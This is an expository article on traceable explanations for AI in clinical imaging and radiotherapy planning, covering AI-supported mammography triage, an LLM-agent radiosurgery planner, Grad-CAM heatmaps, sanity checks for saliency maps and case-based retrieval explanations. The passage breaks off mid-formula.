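# Traceable explanations of AI decisions in clinical imaging and treatment planning

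## What it means to trace an AI decision in imaging and treatment planning

A traceable explanation of an AI decision lets someone follow the decision back to the evidence, steps and software version that produced it. Hospitals use AI to help read scans, developers are building systems that draft radiology reports, and research groups have begun to test AI that proposes radiation plans. A clinician signs the result and is responsible for it. Most of these systems use neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical weights adjusted during training rather than from rules a person wrote. Nobody can tell from the weights why one scan scored higher than another. The field of explainable AI tries to explain such results.

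Particular decisions show most clearly what a clinician might want explained. Two examples are the rating of a screening mammogram and a radiation plan for a brain metastasis, a tumour that has spread to the brain from a cancer elsewhere in the body.

### The mammogram

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how AI-supported reading worked in MASAI, a randomised screening trial in southwest Sweden. A radiographer takes two X-ray views of each breast. Transpara 1.7.0, a commercial program, searches the views for calcifications (specks of calcium, sometimes an early sign of cancer) and soft-tissue lesions, and scores suspicious regions from 1 to 98. It then gives the whole examination a score of up to 10. To get this score, the program takes the maximum of the raw scores from the separate views, as Elhakim,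 Stougaard and colleagues (2023) explain in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. The scale is calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fall on each whole number.

In MASAI this score determined how many radiologists read each examination: one for a score of 1 to 9, and two for a score of 10. The second reader could see the first reader's assessment. Radiologists knew the score from the start but first read the images without marks. If the score was 8 or higher, they then read the images again with the suspicious regions marked. They could clear the woman, recall her for further tests, or refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. They were instructed to recall women with the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

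A person could ask for an explanation at several points on this route: why the examination scored 10, why a mark appears where it does, or why the radiologist recalled her, which is a human decision that the score influenced. A missing mark also needs explaining. The program may have found nothing, it may have found a region that scored 42 or less (the trial's cut-off for showing a mark), or the examination as a whole may have scored below 8, in which case the configuration suppressed every mark. These cases look the same on the radiologist's screen, apart from the overall score.

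Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. This is strong evidence for the procedure as a whole, but it does not help much to explain why one woman's examination scored 10.

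### The radiation plan

In stereotactic radiosurgery, a machine outside the body delivers a large dose of radiation to a small target in the head, without an incision. Treatment takes one to five sessions and is accurate to about a millimetre. *Minimization of Geometric Uncertainties and Setup Errors Improves Tumor Control* describes the preparation at one Japanese cancer hospital. Staff take a CT scan and a contrast-enhanced MRI scan and align the two. A radiation oncologist then outlines the visible tumour and the nearby healthy structures. The tumour plus a 2 mm margin on all sides forms the planning target volume, the region the plan has to cover.

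The healthy structures are the organs at risk. Near a brain metastasis they can include the brainstem, the optic nerves and the cochleae of the inner ear, and each has a dose limit in gray, the unit of absorbed radiation. Planners check these limits on a dose-volume histogram (DVH), a curve showing what share of a structure receives at least each dose. If the curve for the target stands at 96% at the prescribed dose, then 96% of the target gets that dose or more. A DVH holds no information about place: it can show that 8 cubic centimetres of healthy brain receive at least 12 gray, but not which 8. So planners also look at the shape of the dose. *Multicenter evaluation of planning quality in intracranial stereotactic radiotherapy for brain metastases*, which compared plans from Swiss centres, uses a conformity index for this,

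$$CI = \frac{V_{RI}}{V_{TV}}$$

where $V_{RI}$ is the volume that receives the prescribed dose and $V_{TV}$ is the target volume. A value near 1 means that the two volumes are about the same size. (It does not guarantee that they overlap, which is one reason why planners look at the images as well.)

*Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, a system that gives the planning step to a language model. SAGE made new plans for 41 patients whom the researchers' hospital had already treated with 18 gray in a single session. It starts from a description of the anatomy, the prescription and the current state of the optimiser, the part of the planning software that searches for a good dose distribution. The language model adjusts the optimiser's settings, including the priority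 of each competing goal. The planning software then recalculates the dose and returns the new figures to the model. This loop repeats until a plan meets every clinical goal. If none does after ten rounds, SAGE keeps the best one so far. A medical physicist then accepts the plan or returns it with a standard request for better conformity.

The "reasoning" version of SAGE used a model whose training leads it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Its plans reached a median target coverage of 96.8%, compared with 96.5% for the human plans. The study was retrospective, so no patient received one of these plans. In ordinary practice, a plan goes through more steps before it is signed. Under *AAPM‐RSS Medical Physics Practice Guideline 9.b* (Cirino, Benedict and colleagues, 2025), the dosimetrist develops a plan to meet the oncologist's objectives. The physicist then reviews the final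 plan, has the dose calculated independently, and confers with the oncologist until both are confident in the plan.

Some questions about SAGE's decisions have exact answers. For example, it stopped because it met a fixed stopping rule. Other questions have to go to a person. The researchers copied the beam geometry from each patient's original clinical plan, so only the human planner can explain why a beam enters from the left. The hard questions concern trade-offs, such as why the model accepted slightly lower conformity to spare a cochlea. For those, SAGE provides the text that the language model wrote as it worked.

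### The models involved

An image classifier takes an image and returns a category or a number. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) defines segmentation as assigning every pixel to a structure, so a segmentation model's output outlines structures such as the brainstem or a tumour. In radiotherapy, such a model can do some of the outlining, and its mistakes then carry into every later step without warning. If it misdraws the cochlea, for example, the dose-volume histogram (DVH) is calculated correctly but for the wrong tissue.

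A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can write the report that a classifier leaves to the radiologist, though the report may not be good. According to *MammoSeek* (2026), general and medical models of this type perform close to chance on mammograms, partly because software shrinks the whole image to fit the model's input and the calcifications disappear. The MammoSeek system therefore works as an agent: a model calls tools in a loop and uses each result to choose the next step. Its main tool zooms in on the image. SAGE is also an agent, and its tools are the optimiser and the dose calculation.

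Agents make decisions harder to trace because the component that writes the explanation may not be the one that decides. In MammoSeek, the agent reads and assesses the examination, but a separate decision layer combines that assessment with scores from image models to decide whether to recall the patient. A radiologist who takes the agent's findings as the reason for a recall could be wrong if the image scores changed the decision.

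### Four questions inside one "why"

A request to explain a decision can be a request for any of four things, and each calls for a different kind of record.

| Question | Record that answers it | Mammogram in MASAI | Plan by SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What in the image mattered? | Region marks, heatmaps, tests that alter the image | Marks with regional scores | Outlines of the target and the organs at risk |
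| What outside evidence did the system use? | List of the documents or past cases it fetched | None; the program works from the images | Its own earlier priority settings and the doses that resulted |
| Which steps did it take? | Log of actions and results in order | Score, number of readers, consensus meeting, outcome | Up to ten rounds of settings and doses, then the physicist's verdict |
| Which software, data and settings ran? | Record of versions and configuration | Transpara 1.7.0, marks only for scores of 8 to 10 | Planning system, dose algorithm and language model, with their versions and settings |

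People tend to use a heatmap, a coloured overlay that scores image regions by their estimated influence on a prediction, regardless of the question they want to answer. A heatmap over the CT scan would make little sense for SAGE, because its language model works from a description of the anatomy and a set of dose figures. Information from the scan reaches the model only through existing outlines.

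Settings get the least attention of the four, but they can change the outcome by themselves. Transpara has no built-in threshold for recall because its makers do not intend it to read mammograms alone. Elhakim and colleagues therefore had to choose cut-offs when they tested it as a stand-alone reader on 257,671 Danish mammograms. It would have recalled 4.0% of the examinations at a cut-off of about 9.57 and 2.7% at about 9.71. An examination that scored 9.6 would have been recalled only at the lower cut-off, so a full explanation of that recall includes the choice of cut-off, which no image of the breast will show.

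Language models add a further difficulty because they are commonly run with some randomness in the choice of each word, as Nusrat and colleagues ran theirs. A second run on the same patient can therefore take different steps and produce a different plan. A hospital that wants a record of the steps has to store them during the run, because it cannot count on re-creating them later, even with the right version of every component.

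### Plausible and faithful

A record of an AI decision can mislead. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), by Aktas, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bagci, distinguishes two easily confused properties of explanations: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what determined the model's output.

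A heatmap that highlights exactly the mass a radiologist would have circled is a highly plausible explanation, but it may not be evidence that the model used the mass. The review describes how Adebayo and colleagues tested several widely used heatmap methods by replacing a network's trained weights, step by step, with random numbers. This removed everything the network had learned, yet the heatmaps looked similar before and after. Such maps follow the edges and textures of the image, so they would highlight the mass whatever the model had learned. Nobody can tell them by eye from maps that faithfully show what the model used.

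Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a milder form of the problem with breast MRI. In their malignant example, every method designed to explain one specific diagnosis highlighted the lesion. But when they hid the regions each of these methods highlighted across the whole test set, the model's confidence fell at quite different rates.

Explanations can also be faithful to the model but medically implausible, and these are often the useful ones. Wang and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which explanation maps highlighted the small "R" and "L" side markers on the film. The markers made no sense as medical evidence, but the maps were informative because they showed that the model's prediction was driven by the markers, which happened to correlate with the diagnosis.

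Neither property guarantees that the decision is right. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) shows that, for one common network design, a standard heatmap is an exact rearrangement of the score. This makes the map about as faithful as an explanation can be, but it also means the map gives a doctor no independent evidence about whether the score is correct.

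### Explanations outside and inside the decision

Most heatmaps are post hoc explanations, computed after the prediction by a procedure that had no part in making it. A sample report from *BreastXAgent* (2026), a system that rates breast density, shows how easily a written report can obscure this. The report puts the image in density category B and adds that the heatmap is strongest in the central-to-lower breast, "suggesting that the density assessment was mainly influenced by internal breast tissue patterns". This statement describes the heatmap and can be no more faithful than the heatmap is, but a busy reader may take it as the model's reason for the rating.

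The alternative is to build a model that uses the explanation to reach its decision. The model might first predict named findings and then compute the diagnosis from those findings alone, so that a change in the findings changes the diagnosis. Critics of post hoc methods argue that an explanation produced afterwards cannot reliably reconstruct how the model reached its output, and that high-stakes medicine should use built-in explanations instead. But black-box models dominate clinical use today, and somebody has to audit them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* accepts post hoc methods for auditing but favors built-in explanations where performance is comparable.

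In practice, often only part of a system's decision can be traced. Transpara derives its examination score from its regional scores, so a 10 can be traced back to a suspicious region. But a neural network scored that region, and the reason it scored so high can't be traced. With SAGE, the sequence of settings and recalculated doses produced the plan. The model's written deliberation is weaker evidence of how the plan was made, since a log can show that a sentence came before a change of settings but not that it caused the change.

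### Who uses a trace, and when

The radiologist at the workstation has the least time and mostly needs an answer to the first question, where to look. Radiologists also see the trace before they decide, so it can lead them to a wrong answer as well as a right one. MASAI's rule that radiologists first read without the marks looks like a sensible precaution, although they could see the overall score throughout.

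A treatment plan is easier to check than a mammogram score. A physicist can test the plan with an independent dose calculation, regardless of who or what proposed it, and *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* recommends that departments add several layers of checks. A mammogram score can't be tested this way on the day. Its accuracy becomes clear only after a biopsy, or when a cancer that screening missed is found up to two years later. The independent dose calculation can't show whether a better plan was available, however. To judge that, the physicist needs to know what the agent tried and the trade-offs in each attempt.

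Hospitals investigating an error examine the trace some time after the decision. Cirino and colleagues want clinics to run an incident learning system and to tell the physicist about unexpected side effects, so that someone can look for causes. By then the software may have changed, so a record of its version and settings matters more than any picture. Suppose a woman's cancer appears a year after an examination that scored 7, and her radiologist's screen showed no marks. Unless the hospital kept the regional scores, nobody can tell whether the program had picked out the spot where the cancer appeared.

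Regulators focus more on the product than on individual patients, so they need its versions, settings and performance across many cases, plus whatever the law requires the manufacturer to document. A patient wants to know about her own case, and the AI may have little to do with the answer. In MASAI, for example, radiologists could also recall a woman because she had reported a lump, if they could not safely call her mammogram normal.

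## Heatmaps and altered images that show what drove a prediction

People ask what in an image drove a prediction largely because a model can be right for the wrong reason. In shortcut learning, a model learns to rely on something that happens to accompany the diagnosis in its training images instead of on the disease itself. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* lists several cases. Models for pneumonia and COVID-19 relied on signs that a chest X-ray came from a portable machine or a particular hospital. Models for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) relied on the chest drains used to treat it. Mammography models trained on one manufacturer's images learned quirks of its equipment.

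Accuracy figures do not reveal a shortcut if the test images contain it too. A pneumothorax model that depends on chest drains could score well in testing but miss untreated patients, who matter most. Heatmaps are the usual tool for finding such problems. A newer alternative is the counterfactual image, a version of the scan altered just enough to change the prediction.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

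*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced what is now one of the most common heatmap methods in radiology. The method works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, where filters tend to respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects, and the maps still show where those patterns are.

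The method first computes a gradient for every cell of every feature map, which is the rate at which the score for a chosen diagnosis would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over each map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for diagnosis $c$, $A_{ij}^k$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the map. Next, the method multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets every negative total to zero:

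$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

(ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.) Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

Suppose the score is for breast cancer and the last layer has only two feature maps, each of 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to spiky edges, and the second responds to smooth, round outlines of the kind that benign cysts have. If the gradients in the first map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, its weight is their average, 0.5. The second map counts against cancer and has a weight of −0.2. With some made-up responses, the calculation is:

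$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&5\\5&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap has one warm cell at the top left and three blank ones. The three are blank for different reasons, but a radiologist looking at the finished map can't tell them apart. At the bottom right, neither filter responded. At the top right, both responded and the evidence cancelled out. At the bottom left, the evidence was against cancer, and the last step removed it.

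This step made sense for Selvaraju and colleagues, who worked with photographs that might contain both a cat and a dog. Negative cells in such a photograph probably belong to the other animal, and their maps located objects less well without the step. But a radiologist would want to know about evidence against a diagnosis. Their paper also describes a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to mark the regions that lower the score. In the example above, it would mark only the bottom-left cell.

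Erasing the negative cells also makes the heatmap less faithful to the model's score. With the common network design whose heatmap is an exact breakdown of the score, the two match only before those cells are erased. In the example, the cells total 1 before this last step and 2 after it, so the finished map overstates the evidence for cancer.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. The networks in the original paper ended in grids of 14 by 14 cells. If a network takes an image 224 pixels wide and ends in a 7 by 7 grid, each cell is 32 pixels across. On a chest X-ray that covers 35 cm of the patient, that is 5 cm. The contours look smooth on the screen only because the grid has been stretched to the size of the image. A highlighted patch of this size could reflect a nodule, the rib in front of it, or a wire on the skin.

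### Altered images

Even a perfectly sharp heatmap would show only where the important region is. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Grad-CAM easily located the cat in an image, but the map didn't make clear why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular. In a mammogram, a warm patch over a mass doesn't show whether the network responded to the mass's size, outline or density.

A counterfactual image addresses this by showing what the scan would have to look like for the model to predict something else. In principle, it is the image closest to the original that flips the prediction:

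$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\; d(x,z)\quad\text{such that } f(z)\text{ lies on the other side of the threshold}$$

where $x$ is the original scan, $d$ measures how much two images differ, and $f$ is the model's score. Taken literally, this recipe gives useless results, because changes too slight for a person to see can flip a neural network. Selvaraju and colleagues made such a change to a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the network then classified it as an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence.

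Developers therefore restrict the search to realistic images. They train a second network to generate scans, then have it adjust the original until the classifier's prediction flips. They penalise every other difference. Physicians then compare many pairs of original and altered scans and name what changed. In the review's example, a mammogram that a model rates as high risk might be rated low risk if the lesion were smaller or smoother.

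When physicians name the changes, differences between pixels become findings they can count. If they keep writing that the chest drain has disappeared, the model probably depends on drains. The method can also reveal changes that affect the whole image, such as the overall contrast or the grain of one manufacturer's detector, which a heatmap can't show well.

Anyone with the classifier can easily run it on a counterfactual image and confirm that the prediction flipped. It is less certain which change caused the flip. A generator that has learned that drains and pneumothorax go together may remove both, even if the classifier responded only to the drain. Testing this requires making each change separately and rerunning the classifier. Physicians can also name only the changes they recognise, and according to the review, the altered anatomy needs to be checked for realism.

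Researchers have tested counterfactual images much less than heatmaps, at least for mammography. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of work up to January 2026. None of its 14 eligible studies used counterfactual images as its main method.

### Randomising the weights

Most authors who publish heatmaps don't test them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a survey of 490 radiology studies from 2016 to January 2021. Of the 179 studies that included some kind of explanation, only one used a formal measure of its quality.

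*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't require a radiologist. The weight test, described earlier, randomises the trained weights from the output layer down. In the label test, researchers shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised them, and compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the heatmap for a CT scan stays the same when the training diagnoses are assigned at random, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

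Grad-CAM and the plain gradient both passed the test on photographs and small images of digits and clothing. The plain gradient shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the score. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its crisp, attractive pictures barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised.

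With integrated gradients, another popular method, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the positive and negative values became scrambled. The method in effect multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image shows through even when the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no training, and found them very similar.

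In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated the weight test on chest X-rays with eight methods. A method passed if randomising the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient did. Five methods failed on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images. Grad-CAM passed on both, but so did guided backpropagation, which had failed the test on photographs.

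The different pass marks may explain some of this disagreement. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests that the outcome also depends on the images and the task. It used artificial pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the test on these as well. A pass therefore applies to a method on a particular network and kind of image. A hospital that wants to use Grad-CAM on breast MRI can't rely on a result from photographs of birds, but it can run the test again with little computation.

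A pass also shows only that the heatmap depends on what the network learned, so a heatmap that highlights the wrong region could still pass.

Arun and colleagues also compared heatmaps from two separately trained networks of the same design. For pneumothorax, six of the eight methods scored below 0.5 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. A software update could therefore move the highlighted area on the same patient's scan even if accuracy stayed the same. Two networks may use different evidence, so the difference isn't necessarily a fault in the heatmaps.

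### Masking the marked region

Masking, which Poolpol and colleagues used on breast MRI, is a more direct test of faithfulness. They used the deletion test, which hides the hottest parts of the image and measures how far the model's confidence falls. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the hottest parts first. For example, if a model gives a 90% probability of pneumonia, and hiding the hottest tenth of the image lowers this to 30% while hiding a random tenth lowers it only to 85%, the heatmap has highlighted something that affected the prediction.

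Selvaraju and colleagues tested heatmaps on 2,510 photographs. They masked each image patch by patch, recorded how the model's score changed, and checked whether the heatmap ranked the patches in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They concluded that Grad-CAM was the more faithful method, which seems fair as a comparison, although 0.254 is still weak agreement.

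The results of masking depend on what replaces the hidden area. A black square in the middle of a lung is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may react to the square itself. Filling the area with a blur or with healthy-looking tissue can give a different result. Masking also makes evidence that occurs twice look less important than it is. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, hiding one side may barely change the score, even though the model used both.

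### Overlap with radiologists' outlines

Other studies compare heatmaps with outlines that radiologists have drawn. One common measure is intersection over union, the area that the marked region $M$ and the radiologist's outline $R$ share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$IoU = \frac{|M\cap R|}{|M\cup R|}$$

The pointing game is a looser measure than intersection over union. It counts a hit whenever the hottest point of the map falls inside the outline. The two measures can differ a lot. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) includes an example of fluid around the lung in which the map scored a hit in the pointing game with an intersection over union of only 0.078.

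Saporta and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on ten types of finding in chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its average overlap with the reference outlines was still roughly a quarter lower than the benchmark radiologists'. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places at once. The comparison included only images where the model had detected the finding, so missed findings don't explain the gap.

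In the preprint, the model scored 0.969 at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Yet the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether errors like this come from the model or the heatmap. The model might have detected the device from something nearby, or the heatmap might have marked the wrong place.

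For comparison, Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines in their training and validation data into one fixed mask and used it for every patient. The mask holds no information about the individual patient. The scores below range from 0 to 1, rising with correctly marked pixels and falling with wrongly marked ones.

| What marks the abnormal region | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
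| Same average mask for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on radiologists' outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole segments of an image, beat the average mask on both tasks. Grad-CAM was statistically no better than the mask for pneumothorax and worse for pneumonia. XRAI's maps matched the radiologists best, but XRAI failed the weight test on both sets of images, which means its maps did not depend enough on what the network had learned.

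Overlap measures a heatmap's plausibility. If a pneumothorax model relies on the drain, a faithful heatmap will mark the drain and score badly. Arun and colleagues recommend training a separate detection or segmentation model when the goal is to locate the abnormality. That is good advice, but the second model's outline doesn't explain the first model's prediction.

More recent results for mammography are not much better. Pesapane and colleagues report a 2024 benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues in which the heatmap's hottest point fell inside the radiologist's box in 41% of cases for Grad-CAM and in 30% and 35% for two variants. Counting only the cancers the model had correctly detected raised these figures by at most one percentage point, so the classifier's mistakes were not the main reason the heatmaps missed. Mellado and colleagues reached 64% in 2025 with a more specialised method, but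 the two studies are not directly comparable.

Five of the 14 mammography studies offered only heatmaps or other explanations that looked right. Only two checked whether their explanations held up on data from other sources, and none tested whether explanations helped radiologists read mammograms.

Overlap can also be the wrong standard, because some mammography models predict the risk of cancer years ahead, when there may be no lesion to outline. Pesapane and colleagues describe work by Klanecek and colleagues on how the heatmaps of one such model change with the time to diagnosis. For cancers diagnosed within about a year, the maps concentrated on places that looked like lesions. Beyond three years, they reflected general features of the breast, such as density. A diffuse map would fail the pointing game but may accurately show what a long-term risk model uses.

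### Catching gross errors

Heatmaps are still a quick way to find gross errors. A reviewer doesn't need a reference outline to see that a warm patch over the letter "L" in the corner of an X-ray is a bad sign. One person can check hundreds of maps in an afternoon, and most existing networks can produce them without changes.

In an example from outside medicine, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It did well on similar pictures but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test. The Grad-CAM heatmaps concentrated on faces and hairstyles, which led the researchers to suspect that the network was relying on gender. They checked the training data and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Retraining with added female doctors and male nurses raised accuracy on the balanced test to 90%,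 which, together with the count, confirmed the suspicion.

Some evidence supports the same use in radiology. Clinicians who reviewed 100 heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, found that 9% showed attention to artefacts. All 100 predictions were correct, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this. The clinicians also rated the maps 4.39 out of 5 on average for plausibility, but that rating can't show that the remaining maps were faithful.

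This defence of heatmaps holds when the shortcut is compact and lies well away from the disease, as a text marker does. It is much weaker for chest drains, which sit in the same space as the trapped air, often within the same coarse cell of the heatmap. It fails for a scanner's characteristic texture, which covers the whole image. In the last two cases the heatmap may look normal, so normal-looking heatmaps are poor evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

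A heatmap can also mark the right place when the prediction is badly wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues caused their network to misclassify a picture of a cat and a dog as an airliner, then used Grad-CAM to produce maps for the cat and the dog. The maps still marked the right animals, although the network now gave both a probability of practically zero. The researchers present this as a sign of robustness, and in a way it is, but it also means that a heatmap for "tumour" could sit exactly on the tumour while the model gives a tumour a probability near zero.

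For these reasons, heatmaps are probably more useful to someone auditing a model across many scans than to a radiologist with one patient. If the heatmaps suggest that the model relies on a text marker, an auditor can cover the marker, run the model again and see whether the predictions change. A radiologist usually has only one heatmap, or perhaps two that disagree if the software offers several methods. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns against choosing the heatmap that fits the radiologist's own impression. It recommends looking at the validation data, reporting the discrepancy to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and judging the scan independently of both heatmaps.

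## Explaining a prediction by comparison with past cases

Comparison with past cases, like counterfactual images, is meant to show what a heatmap leaves out, such as which feature of a mass raised the score. The software shows the new scan beside similar earlier scans from patients whose diagnoses are known. Doctors make similar comparisons when they look for a matching picture in a textbook or ask a colleague for a second opinion, so these cases can look very convincing even when the model did not use them to make its decision.

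### Finding the nearest cases

Searching an archive by image instead of by keyword is called content-based image retrieval. A neural network first turns every archived scan into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image so that similar images lie close together. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, describe SMILY, a search tool for pathologists that uses 128 numbers per image. The same network then embeds the new scan, and the software compares the two lists, usually by cosine similarity:

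$$\cos(q,a)=\frac{\sum_i q_i a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the new scan and $a$ is the embedding of an archived one. If each embedding had only two numbers, such as (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.

The software returns the archived scans with the highest values, the nearest neighbours, along with their confirmed diagnoses. *CheXtriev* (2026), a system for chest X-rays, searches its whole index exactly. Larger images need an extra step because one scan produces many embeddings. *Content-based 3D Image Retrieval and a ColBERT-inspired Re-ranking for Tumor Flagging* (2025) embeds a 3D scan slice by slice. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) works with small patches of tissue and groups the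 matching patches by patient case. It then checks the match in both directions, so that a single coincidental resemblance doesn't push a case up the list. (Departments can search past radiation plans in a similar way.)

Suppose a classifier gives a breast mass a 71% probability of cancer, and a search of the archive returns these made-up neighbours:

| Neighbour | Cosine similarity | Confirmed diagnosis |
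|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Benign |
| 2 | 0.93 | Malignant |
| 3 | 0.92 | Benign |
| 4 | 0.90 | Malignant |
| 5 | 0.89 | Benign |

A simple vote is three to two for benign, which gives a 40% probability of cancer. Weighting each vote by its similarity also gives 40%, because the similarities are nearly equal.

Both calculations are correct. Cosine similarity weights all the numbers in the embedding equally, while the classifier has learned a separate weight for each. If the classifier gives a large weight to a few numbers that track spiky edges, a spiky mass can score high even though most of its neighbours are benign masses in similar tissue. The disagreement is a good reason for the radiologist to look again, but the neighbours can't explain why the classifier gave 71%.

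In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) measured how often a network's prediction matched the label of the single nearest training image, using non-medical images. With embeddings from the network's last layer, the two agreed on 99.8% of handwritten digits but 88% of small colour photographs. With embeddings from the first layer, agreement on the photographs dropped to 33%. There is even less reason to expect agreement if the search uses a different network from the classifier's.

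### Whether the cases took part in the decision

The neighbours in the example above are a post hoc explanation: the classifier would give the same score if the archive were empty.

A prototype network stores a small set of examples, or parts of examples, called prototypes. It computes its score from how closely the new image resembles them.

Other systems search a full archive for every new patient and compute the prediction from the cases they find. *DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmedical 2026* (2026) describes a simple system that labels radiology images with medical concepts. It finds the 50 nearest images, adds up the similarities of those labelled with a given concept, and assigns the concept if the sum reaches 35% of the maximum possible. The developers chose 50 after trying several numbers. *Prospects and challenges of deep learning in gynecologic malignancies* explains that using too few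 neighbours can make a model overfit, and using too many can bring in irrelevant cases.

The removal test shows whether a retrieved case took part in the decision by deleting the case, running the system again and checking whether the output changes. If the sixth-nearest mass in the example is malignant, deleting the first neighbour moves the sixth into the top five and changes the vote to three to two for cancer. The classifier's score stays at 71% because the classifier does not use the archive to compute it.

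One argument for post hoc neighbours is that the classifier learned from these same cases, so they shaped its weights. Testing this means retraining the classifier without them, an approach that *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) traces to work by Cook and Weisberg in 1982. Yadav and Chaudhuri tried it on 500 test images from each of their two collections. For each image, they removed between one and 20 of its nearest neighbours from the training data and trained a new network from scratch. The predicted label changed for at most 1% of the digits and for 19% to 23% of the photographs.

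The result for the photographs is probably not evidence that the neighbours mattered. Removing 20 neighbours changed no more labels than removing one. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control run that retrained the network with nothing removed, and two training runs can easily produce different labels for hard images. The network's error on the photographs also fell about twice as often as it rose, which is odd if the removed neighbours had supported the right answer.

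An unchanged output is also hard to interpret. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) points out that deleting one training example may have little effect when others keep the boundary between the classes in place. Similarly, masking one lung in a scan that shows pneumonia in both may not change the output, because the disease is still visible in the other lung. Removing several similar training cases together is a better test than removing one.

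### How a prototype network computes its score

Work on medical prototype networks largely began with *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021). *IAIA-BL* adapted ProtoPNet, a network that Chen and colleagues had tested on photographs of birds, to classify the edges of masses on mammograms. An edge can be circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (with spikes that radiate outwards). Spiculated masses are the most worrying.

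The network turns the area around the mass into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, with 512 numbers in each cell. It also stores 11 prototypes of 512 numbers each: four for circumscribed edges, three for indistinct edges and four for spiculated edges. During training, the software repeatedly replaces each prototype with the closest matching cell from a training image with the same type of edge, so every prototype corresponds to a patch of a real patient's mammogram, which the software can display.

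For a new image, the network computes the squared distance $d$ between a prototype and each cell, and converts it into a similarity:

$$s=\log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}$$

The tiny number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, a distance of 1 gives 0.69, and a distance of 9 gives 0.11. The network averages the nine highest of the 196 similarities to get one score per prototype. It then multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds the results to get a total for each type of edge. A short formula turns the three totals into a score for malignancy:

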